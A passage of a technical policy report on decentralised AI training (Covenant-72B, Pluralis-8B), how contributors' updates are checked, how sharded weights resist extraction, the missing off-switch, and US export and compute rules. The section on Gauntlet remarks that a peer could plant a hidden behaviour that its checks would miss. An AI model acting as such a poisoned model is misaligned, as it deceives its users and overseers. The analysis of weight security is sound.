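The compression method, SparseLoCo, sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. If Δ is a peer's difference in one round and e is what it has held back from earlier rounds, the peer sends

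s = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)),

and then holds back βe + Δ − s. Top-k keeps the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, Q rounds them to two bits, and β, set at 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly. Each value also needs 12 bits to mark its position in the block. A block thus shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, or about 146 times. Since the peers exchange only once in 30 steps, they send roughly 4,400 times less than if they shared 32-bit gradients at every step.

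Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. They give the peers' maximum speeds as 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, which are too slow for a 70-second exchange. At those speeds, uploading one compressed update of about 2 GB would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading sixteen would take more than eight. Links eight times faster would roughly match the reported time, so the paper may mean megabytes per second. If so, the peers had connections that few homes have. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, says that the peers used home internet connections, but that would be hard to believe at any speed because the machines are so expensive.

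### Checking the work of strangers

An open network that pays for contributions attracts people who want to be paid without doing the work. Covenant's checking system, Gauntlet, runs quick tests on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date, and examines a sample of peers more closely. For each sampled peer, the validator applies the peer's update to the model and measures how much the prediction error falls on a small amount of text assigned to that peer and on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the peer probably copied someone else's work, and it receives a negative score. Gauntlet also keeps a long-term ranking of peers and rescales unusually large updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

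On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. At least 70 took part over the whole run. This figure is a minimum because Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain identities, which can pass from one owner to another.

These checks deal with laziness and crude sabotage. They measure only prediction error, so a participant who improved the model while also teaching it a hidden behaviour might pass. The paper reports no test of this.

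### Results and scale

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The prompts contained no examples, which partly explains why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report.

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
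| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B beats Llama 2 on two of seven tests, with a little over half the training compute. It took the lead on MMLU only in a final phase of training on 14 billion tokens of better data. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below Llama 2. The data may therefore explain the results as much as the training method does, and nobody has trained the same model at this size both over the internet and conventionally. Llama 2 is also an old baseline. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as a standard model for 2023 or 2024, notable mainly for how it was trained.

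The run was also small compared with the compute thresholds in AI laws. Its 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP is about a twentieth of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ and a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

Several projects claim larger models than Covenant-72B, but none appears to have used more compute. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025 over ordinary internet connections. On its website, however, the company calls the run a 4,000-step proof of concept and says that it simulated the slow connection with software. Orion-100B, from mid-2026, had 100 billion weights and was trained over the internet on 48 single chips in five US data centres. The run was stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of what Covenant-72B used.

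Bittensor participants also planned a run with a trillion weights for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. The model that Covenant's former project produced that summer had 10 billion weights. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in which participants took turns improving the best model so far, rather than training one large model together.

### How far such runs could grow

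Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and late 2025, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs such as Grok 4's. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI does not expect this to happen within the decade, mainly because of doubts about money and participation. It estimates how large a network could become from two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Bitcoin's machines are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these cases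 that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute.

The article by Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which looks too high, since the settings in the Covenant paper imply about 7 × 10¹⁶. The lower figure also fits the forecast better, because growth of about 30 times from there reaches the Folding@home level. The low end of the range, fifty times the compute of Covenant-72B, already matters for regulators because it is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold but below California's.

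The hardware exists. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which the largest single site has less than 2%. Bringing enough of it into one run is harder, for these reasons:

- **Memory.** In data-parallel runs like INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant must hold a full replica, so a larger model excludes more people. Orion-100B gets around this by giving each chip only a few layers, as does the startup Pluralis.
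- **Number of replicas.** Going from one replica to eight costs as much quality as cutting training compute by a third, by Epoch AI's reading of Google's experiments. Extended to 10,000 replicas, the trend implies that a run would need six times the compute of a centralised one. Cruz sees diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen.
- **Money.** Covenant's 6,190 rounds would take about 91 days. Renting 17 servers for that long at $50 an hour costs nearly $2 million, and a run at the frontier would need a thousand times more compute or above. Companies that can afford this can also build data centres, which are more efficient.

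### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning. It suits scattered machines better than pre-training does, because they can write trial answers to different problems without communicating. They can also use weights that are a few updates old, so one machine's slow download need not delay the others. A machine that only writes answers doesn't have to store gradients or optimiser data, so it needs about two bytes of memory per weight instead of 16, plus working memory.

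Prime Intellect tried this with an open network of contributors, who helped train a 32-billion-weight model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the project as the first large-scale experiment of its kind. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and the machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. This was partly because the software discarded sets of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from.

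It is less certain whether the training helped. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from, though they note that reinforcement learning in general may be the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### The case for and against

Supporters see decentralised training as a check on a few powerful companies. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that the rising cost of frontier models concentrates AI in the hands of companies and states, creating points of control that someone could capture or misuse. They consider openly published models the best counterweight, and argue that pooling chips could supply the compute their makers lack. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that a network can use devices people already own, wherever electricity is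 cheap. Covenant-72B is poor evidence that such devices are enough, because its peers needed data-centre hardware.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could also give access to private data. People and firms that would not hand their conversations, vehicle records or camera footage to an AI company might train on them locally and share only the resulting updates. The data would not have to cross a border, which could make international projects easier. So far this is only a hope, since INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used public datasets. Gauntlet works because the validator has the text that each peer was supposed to train on, so a network of strangers with private data would need some other way to catch cheats.

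The main worry is that the same methods could spread dangerous capabilities. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so, since a decentralised network could then become the main source of powerful open models. They also warn that such a network would have no off-switch, because if some machines shut down, the rest could reorganise and continue training or running the model. They do not judge whether decentralisation is good overall, and they say governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve.

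That condition holds today, because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3, which took about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant's release therefore gave nobody access to a new level of capability. The argument would change if decentralised runs came close to the best open models. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs limit which models a government can regulate if its enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres.

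### Who is responsible, and what an authority could see

Dividing the compute of Covenant-72B equally among 70 participants gives about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP each, far below any legal threshold. The participants also had little say in the model. Covenant AI designed it, prepared the data, set the training schedule and changed the settings when progress slowed. It later trained the chat version itself. Although the network was open, a regulator in March 2026 could have directed questions to a named company.

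In April the company left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network billed as having no ruler. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied a central allegation, that he had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, and said he had no power to do so. Whether he had that power matters to a regulator, because someone who can cut off payments can probably stop a training run.

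BlockEden.xyz says participants then restarted Covenant's projects from the published code, without a central operator. If this is right, an order to Covenant AI would not have shut the network down. Someone still had to organise the competition that followed, and someone published its model from a Hugging Face account. A law could place duties on whoever does these things, but it would have to allow for that party changing during a run.

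An authority could see much of such a run without asking anyone. Prime Intellect showed the progress of INTELLECT-1 on a public dashboard. Bittensor's ledger shows which identities took part in Covenant-72B, though not who was behind them, and Cloudflare would have had records of the accounts that stored the updates. Covenant AI also published the model in stages. Its Hugging Face page, *Covenant72B*, gave the model's size and at one point listed 420 billion tokens of training. From these two numbers, anyone could work out that the run had used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP by then. Google and OpenAI have not published the figures needed to do the same for Gemini or GPT-4.5.

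Publishing a model's weights helps an authority test the model, but also makes it impossible to recall. Covenant AI released its weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and every peer already had a full copy.

These projects made evidence of their work public because they needed to attract strangers and, in Bittensor's case, buyers for a cryptocurrency. A closed group of firms could use the same methods without a public ledger or dashboard, but its members would still have to buy servers like Covenant's or rent them from a cloud company.

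## Weights held in pieces: Pluralis and the US control on model weights

In data parallelism, every replica is a complete copy of the model, so each new participant is one more place from which someone could steal it. Model parallelism divides a single copy among the participants. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight. Eight replicas take up 8,000 GB, and a thief who steals any one of them has the whole model. If a developer instead splits one copy into 32 pipeline stages, each node (a participating machine) holds about 31 GB, which cannot answer a question by itself.

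Real networks combine the two methods, because otherwise the failure of one machine would take out a whole stage. Eight replicas of 32 stages occupy 256 nodes, which still store 8,000 GB in total, but an attacker now needs at least one node from every stage. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting into each node, the chance of obtaining a complete model from eight whole copies on eight nodes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 stages it is (1 − 0.9⁸)³², or about one in 67 million. Break-ins are rarely independent, though, and one administrator password that opens all 256 nodes would expose the whole model.

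The calculation also assumes that weights do not move between devices. Fully sharded data parallelism violates this assumption because it passes every weight through every chip, where the weight could be saved. Nodes in a pipeline mainly exchange activations, so pipeline parallelism is better suited to a network in which nobody is supposed to have the whole model.

### How Pluralis trains a divided model

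Most decentralised projects, including Covenant-72B, give every participant all the weights. Alexander Long of the startup Pluralis Research told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to train portions of a model on separate computers instead. The resulting system is called Agora. Its main test so far is Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and trained 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion). It used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1.

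Pluralis cut the model's 32 layers into seven stages and opened five of them to outside contributors:

| Stage | Layers | Nodes run by Pluralis | Nodes run by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (start of the model) | 6 | 8 | None |
| Each of five body stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 at a time |
| Tail (end of the model) | 6 | 16 | None |

Programs called trainers send each passage of text through one node in every stage, then send the gradients back along the same route. Each node has access only to its own layers, and the trainers, which track the route, hold no weights.

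The obstacle is the size of the activations. A 4,096-token passage produces 671 megabits of them at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s, while a typical contributor's node needed about 0.3 seconds to compute. Pluralis therefore built the layers so that what they add to a token's 5,120 numbers always lies in the same subspace of about 51 dimensions. The sender transmits only the coordinates in that subspace and the receiver reconstructs the rest exactly, which cuts traffic by a factor of 100. To keep copies of the same stage from drifting apart, the nodes holding them average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, covering the whole stage every 400 steps.

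Because each node holds so little, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough to take part, whereas Covenant-72B required eight B200s. The run had 330 contributor nodes, though not all at the same time. Many were probably not home computers, because the median node had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a 703 Mbit/s connection. Pluralis says its runs also draw on cloud providers and GPU marketplaces.

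Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as a conventional H100 cluster. Its training loss stayed slightly above that of a centralised reference run, which covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because the reference run used the same compression, the gap reflects the effect of unreliable machines and links but not any effect of compression. In a separate project, Cruz claims that Orion-100B, which had 16 stages, reached about 65% of data-centre speed.

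Avraham and colleagues expect the method to become easier with larger models. If a model's layers become twice as wide, traffic between stages doubles but the computing inside each stage quadruples, which leaves more time for transfers to run alongside the computing. But a larger model may also need more stages, and each one adds a trip over the network.

### Why Pluralis wants nobody to hold the weights

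The reason is mainly economic. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that companies will stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that volunteers cannot replace them. By his count, Folding@home at its peak had about a three-hundredth of the speed of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024, while Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, drew about 70 times as much power as those chips would. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison is better evidence that payment attracts hardware than that enough suitable chips are available.

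Long proposes to pay contributors with a share of the model. They would receive credentials in proportion to the compute they supply, and could use these to run the model or sell access to it. This works only if the model runs nowhere else, because a data centre with a copy of the weights would serve the model more cheaply and the credentials would be worthless. Long therefore requires the model to be "unextractable", meaning that no person or group should be able to get a usable version out of the network without using more compute than it would take to train one from scratch.

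Long also sees a safety benefit. Anyone with open weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, whereas changing a model in his network would require many participants to agree. How much protection this gives depends on who the participants are, and Long accepts that those with more compute would have more influence.

### Could someone assemble the whole model?

Pluralis could have assembled the full weights of Pluralis-8B at any time. It had nodes in all seven stages, nobody else took part in the first 5,000 steps, and its nodes saved the stages to cloud storage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but they concede that this run was not decentralised and needed Pluralis's nodes. Their claim is true only of the contributors, who never received the head or the tail.

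If a network opened every stage to outsiders, an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new identities until he had collected them all. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to make the pieces expire. At regular intervals, two neighbouring stages agree on a random matrix M. The first multiplies its outgoing weights V by M, and the second multiplies its incoming weights U by the inverse:

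V → VM, U → M⁻¹U.

Since VM × M⁻¹U = VU, the model gives the same answers as before. Both nodes then delete M. Old pieces no longer work with new ones. For example, if V is 3 and U is 4, their product is 12. With M = 2, they become 6 and 2, and the product is still 12, but a thief who combines the new 6 with the old 4 gets 24.

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of success from the attacker's share of the nodes (p) and the number of replicas (R), stages (S) and intervals (T). Without the transforms, the chance is roughly (pRT)^S. With them, it is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, because the attacker must collect every stage at almost the same time. For an attacker with 1% of the nodes in a network with ten replicas, the estimate without the transforms reaches 100% after ten intervals. With them, the chance after 1,000 intervals is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ if the model has 32 stages, but about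 22% if it has seven, like Pluralis-8B. The formulas are crude, but they imply that this method would give little protection to a model split into few pieces.

An attacker with mismatched pieces can also try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama with about one billion weights and found that the repair took at least 60% of the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. Needing that much compute would stop most individuals, but a government or large company might find a saving of up to 40% worthwhile. The result also falls short of Long's 2024 definition, which requires the theft to cost more than new training.

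The evidence is preliminary in other ways. The experiments simulated the network on a single machine and did not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar clues. The method also assumes that most participants are honest. Pluralis-8B does not appear to have used it, since the run's published settings list no such transforms and name AdamW as the optimiser. Long and colleagues used Muon, whose updates are compatible with the transforms. Hiding the weights also does not prevent imitation, because others can train a new model on the answers of a model they are allowed to query.

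### Running a divided model

If no one holds all of a model's weights, the model must also be run across several machines. Petals, a system for volunteers, showed that this is possible. Each volunteer hosts some of the layers, and a request passes through enough machines to cover the whole model. Long cites a speed of up to six tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights.

A model generates one token at a time, and each token must pass through every stage before the next can start, which limits speed. If each of 32 stages adds 30 milliseconds of delay, a token takes almost a second. A network can serve many users in parallel, but this doesn't shorten the delay for each user.

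Long and colleagues note that Petals, which was not designed for secrecy, has no mechanism to prevent weight extraction. They propose using their transforms for inference too. They estimate that, for the small Llama model, a transform every 30 seconds would add about 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 transforms, the model's perplexity had changed by less than 0.01. Kryś and colleagues report that Prime Intellect is also working on decentralised inference.

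### Who could switch it off

Long calls the "No-Off Problem", the lack of an off-switch, the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal. Kryś and colleagues warn about it too. Payment makes the problem worse, because people who earn money from a model have a reason to keep it online. According to Kryś and colleagues, open-weight models are different because running them for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres where a government can intervene. With a true peer-to-peer network, a government might have nowhere to intervene.

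Dividing the model creates a weakness, however. The remaining machines must hold every stage between them, as well as have room for the whole model. In the earlier example with 256 nodes, an authority that removed the eight nodes holding one stage would stop the model even though 248 were still running. To eliminate eight complete replicas, it would have to find all eight. The network could recover if someone had saved the missing stage, so its members would want many backups, but each backup would make theft easier.

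Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B by turning off the eight nodes that held the model's head. It also ran the Authorizer, a server that gave every participant a temporary credential and could refuse to renew it. Contributors had no such power, and when many of them left at once around step 40,000, training continued and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. In an undated snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard, the company supplied 92% of the computing capacity. The training loss shown suggests that the snapshot was taken early in the run. Pluralis's share was later closer to 56%, based on the capacity that Avraham and colleagues list for each stage and assuming that all of the company's nodes were equally fast.

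The company wants to reduce this dependence. Pluralis writes on its website that if a jurisdiction revoked contracts for cloud chips, training should slow rather than halt. In September 2026 it tested a 13-billion-weight model whose nodes passed activations directly to one another, without central trainers. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, nodes coordinate through signed records in a "Metadata Store". Whoever operates that store may still be able to interrupt training.

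Long describes one emergency measure in which outsiders join a dangerous training run and spoil it with bad updates. This would be expensive, and it would fail if the network could check every contribution with little compute. It also wouldn't work against a finished model.

Long argued in 2024 that decentralised training would be safer because the code and data are public. Long and colleagues now warn that their transforms prevent anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. That rules out some safety tests and could help people run harmful services without fear of takedown. A regulator deciding whether to stop a model could still query it like any other user, but could not examine its weights. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish records of its behaviour.

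### Would the AI Diffusion Rule have covered a shard?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, placed export controls on the weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless those weights were published. It defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine an AI model's outputs in response to inputs. The department never enforced the rule and later rescinded it, so nobody had to decide how it applied to a model split into pieces.

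This definition described a single number and set no minimum quantity. Read literally, it covered the 31 billion numbers in one pipeline stage as well as the full trillion. But a stage might not have counted if the definition was read in light of the rule's purpose, because the recipient of one stage cannot run the model. The text did not resolve this. The threshold was clearer. It was based on the compute used to train the model, so cutting a finished model into pieces would not have brought any piece below 10²⁶ operations.

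Suppose a US company trained such a model at home and sent eight of its 32 stages to each of four countries. It would have exported weights four times without sending anyone a working model. The rule had no method for adding up such shipments or for considering whether the four recipients could run the model together.

The rule is harder to apply when training crosses borders. If a node in Brazil trains one stage from random starting numbers, that stage's weights are produced in Brazil. Activations and gradients cross the border, but the definition does not mention them. The rule did cover some weights produced abroad with advanced chips that depend on US technology, so foreign training would not always have fallen outside it.

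Pluralis's method also sends weights between nodes. A contributor who joined Pluralis-8B first downloaded a complete stage. Nodes holding the same stage then exchanged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, or about 3,000 times over the run. If the model had been large enough and the nodes in different countries, each exchange could have counted as an export on the literal reading of the rule. Pluralis would have been the obvious party to apply for a licence for Pluralis-8B, because its servers admitted the nodes and assigned the stages. The rule did not specify whether each participant in a network without an operator would have been an exporter.

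The exemption for published weights would have covered a model like Covenant-72B, which anyone can download, at any size. A model of the kind Long proposes would have counted as closed, even though its design is meant to keep the weights from everyone. Neither project came near the threshold, and Pluralis-8B used about 1/3,200 of it.

### Sharding as a way to protect weights

A developer can also divide a model to make theft harder. Under split custody, no employee or site has access to every shard, so a thief needs several accomplices or several break-ins. The developer can encrypt each stored shard with a different key and give the keys to different people. But ordinary chips can only compute on decrypted weights, so the weights are exposed while the model runs. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights in a protected part of the chip's memory.

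Secret sharing, a stronger form of splitting from cryptography, replaces each weight w with two random-looking numbers, a and b, such that a + b = w. Someone who has only one of the numbers learns nothing about w, whereas someone who steals a pipeline stage can read its layers. But each share is as large as the whole model, and computing with shares requires a lot of communication. Long and colleagues consider cryptographic methods too inefficient at scale, so they use transforms instead.

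*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing. A developer could follow this advice and still split the weights among a few secure systems, but spreading shards over hundreds of strangers' machines goes against it.

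Another safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic described such limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. Limits work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. At 10 Mbit/s, copying out a 1,000 GB model would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice.

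Sharding can undermine this protection. Sending out a 31 GB stage at 10 Mbit/s takes only seven hours, so if the limit applied separately to each of 32 nodes, an attacker who controlled them all could steal the whole model in that time. Training over the internet would also not work under such a limit. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need at least 113 Mbit/s at busy moments, which is enough to send out the same stage in 37 minutes. A developer who wants both safeguards would have to keep the shards behind a common perimeter and apply the limit to the total traffic leaving it.

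## Rules that defined a cluster by its network links: US export controls and Executive Order 14110

The US government has used network speed to decide which chips and computers to regulate. Its export controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. A year later, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large groups of machines with fast networks between them. Both rules treated fast links as a sign of large-scale computing, since chips that share a training run normally exchange data at every step.

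### The bandwidth test of October 2022

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said it would refuse most applications. The rule covered only chips that met two conditions. First, a chip's connections to chips other than memory had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, counting both directions. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operated on, had to be at least 4,800. The bureau later named this product total processing performance (TPP). A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of exactly 4,800.

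Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, had 600 GB/s links and a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The bureau seems to have based both limits on it. Exporters could check a chip without testing it, because the bureau used the highest figures in the maker's manual or brochure. The link condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so slowing a chip's links with a software setting that a buyer could reverse would not have exempted it.

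The bureau said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, other military uses and surveillance. Limiting links serves that aim because the largest computations need thousands of chips working together, and slower links make methods such as tensor parallelism less efficient. Chinese buyers could still get fast chips, but those chips worked less well together. The condition also left powerful gaming cards unrestricted because their links are slow.

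The same rule defined a "supercomputer" as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the volume is roughly that of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Exporters needed a licence to supply certain items for such a machine in China. One company complained to the bureau that an installation below the limit could later grow past it without the exporter knowing. Because the definition depends on volume, it is also unclear how it applies to one computation that runs in several halls.

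### The A800, the H800 and the end of the test

Nvidia responded by making chips for China that computed as fast as the originals but had slower links. The A800 replaced the A100, and the H800 replaced the H100. The H800's connection to the rest of its server added about 128 GB/s to the 400 GB/s in the table, but the total was still below the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips | Covered by the 2022 test | Covered by the 2023 test |
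|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as controlled ones. From 17 November 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled, whatever its links.

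The bureau also added a test of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now came under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92. This was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the target as workarounds that "string them together". If a maker divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 810 mm² into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 270 mm². Its density is therefore 5.93, and it remains controlled.

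Without the link condition, the bureau needed another way to spare gaming cards. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker did not design or market them for data centres. More powerful gaming chips could go to China if the exporter notified the bureau first and the bureau raised no objection within 25 days. Whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres is harder to check than its bandwidth, since the answer depends partly on how a company describes its product.

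For its next chip for China, the H20, Nvidia again cut the feature the rule measured, slowing the arithmetic but keeping the full 900 GB/s link.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 with slower links

The 2023 revision restricted new sales but did nothing about H800s already in China. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

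6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3. The main training phase took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the company designed the model and its software around the hardware. The H800's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, so a chip could send at most 200 GB/s to others in its server, and about 160 GB/s in practice. Each eight-chip server also had eight network cards, which each sent about 40 GB/s to other servers. DeepSeek made four main choices:

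1. It did not use tensor parallelism for training. It cut the model into 16 pipeline blocks and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. To make the model fit, the engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results.
2. It restricted the choice of experts. Each token uses eight of a layer's 256 specialised experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek's router picks experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and the faster links inside the server pass it to the right chips. This cuts network traffic by up to half.
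3. It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers and returned the results as 16-bit numbers. For each number, this takes three bytes for the round trip instead of four.
4. It overlapped communication with computing. Moving tokens between experts took about as long as the computing itself, so chips that did one and then the other would have stood idle for about half the time. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule pairs the forward pass of one portion of text with the backward pass of another. While the chip computes for one, it sends data for the other.

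These measures used extra memory and processing capacity. DualPipe keeps two copies of the weights, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15%, to handle communication. Zhao and colleagues want future hardware to take over that work.

The cluster still ran efficiently. Each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7% of its maximum 16-bit speed. A stricter count of operations gives 38.9%. Meta reached 38 to 43% on H100s with full-speed links. The comparison favors DeepSeek because it did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek also published no matching run on H100s, so outsiders can't tell how much the slower links delayed training. Mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any hardware, and DeepSeek might have chosen them even with full-speed links.

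DeepSeek-V3 shows that the 2022 limit did not prevent efficient training of a large model. The limit probably would have hampered a design like Llama 3, which relied on tensor parallelism inside each server. The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

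### What Executive Order 14110 counted as a cluster

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after the bureau announced the end of its bandwidth test. The Order brought link speed back for a different purpose. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cluster was a set of machines that met three conditions:

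- they were physically together in a single data centre;
- networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively";
- together they had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link. If A is linked to B at more than 100 Gbit/s, and B is linked to C at more than 100 Gbit/s, all three count as one cluster and their computing power is added together.

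The Order's network condition was much easier to meet than the export test. The export limit of 600 GB/s, or 4,800 Gbit/s, applied to all the connections of one chip combined, whereas the Order's figure applied to the network between machines. DeepSeek's servers, with their 400 Gbit/s network cards, would have easily met the Order's network condition. But the whole cluster could perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a fiftieth of the amount that required a report.

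The figures from Zhao and colleagues imply a peak of 432/0.4373, or about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second for an H800, and the H100 has the same peak. The Order's limit therefore corresponds to

10²⁰ ÷ (9.88 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

Since the Order did not specify a bit length, a company could also have counted 8-bit operations, which would halve the number of chips needed to reach the limit to about 51,000. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. If the company counted sparse 8-bit operations, about 25,000 H100s would reach the limit. The same cluster could therefore be well above or well below the limit, depending on which of the chip's listed speeds its owner used.

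The Order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster at the limit would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to do that much computing. A developer willing to train for 100 days would need only about 29,000 H100s, counted at their 16-bit speed. The cluster limit therefore did not cover every site where such a model could be trained, and the government would have learned of some runs only through the separate duty on models.

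### The 2024 proposal and SB 1047

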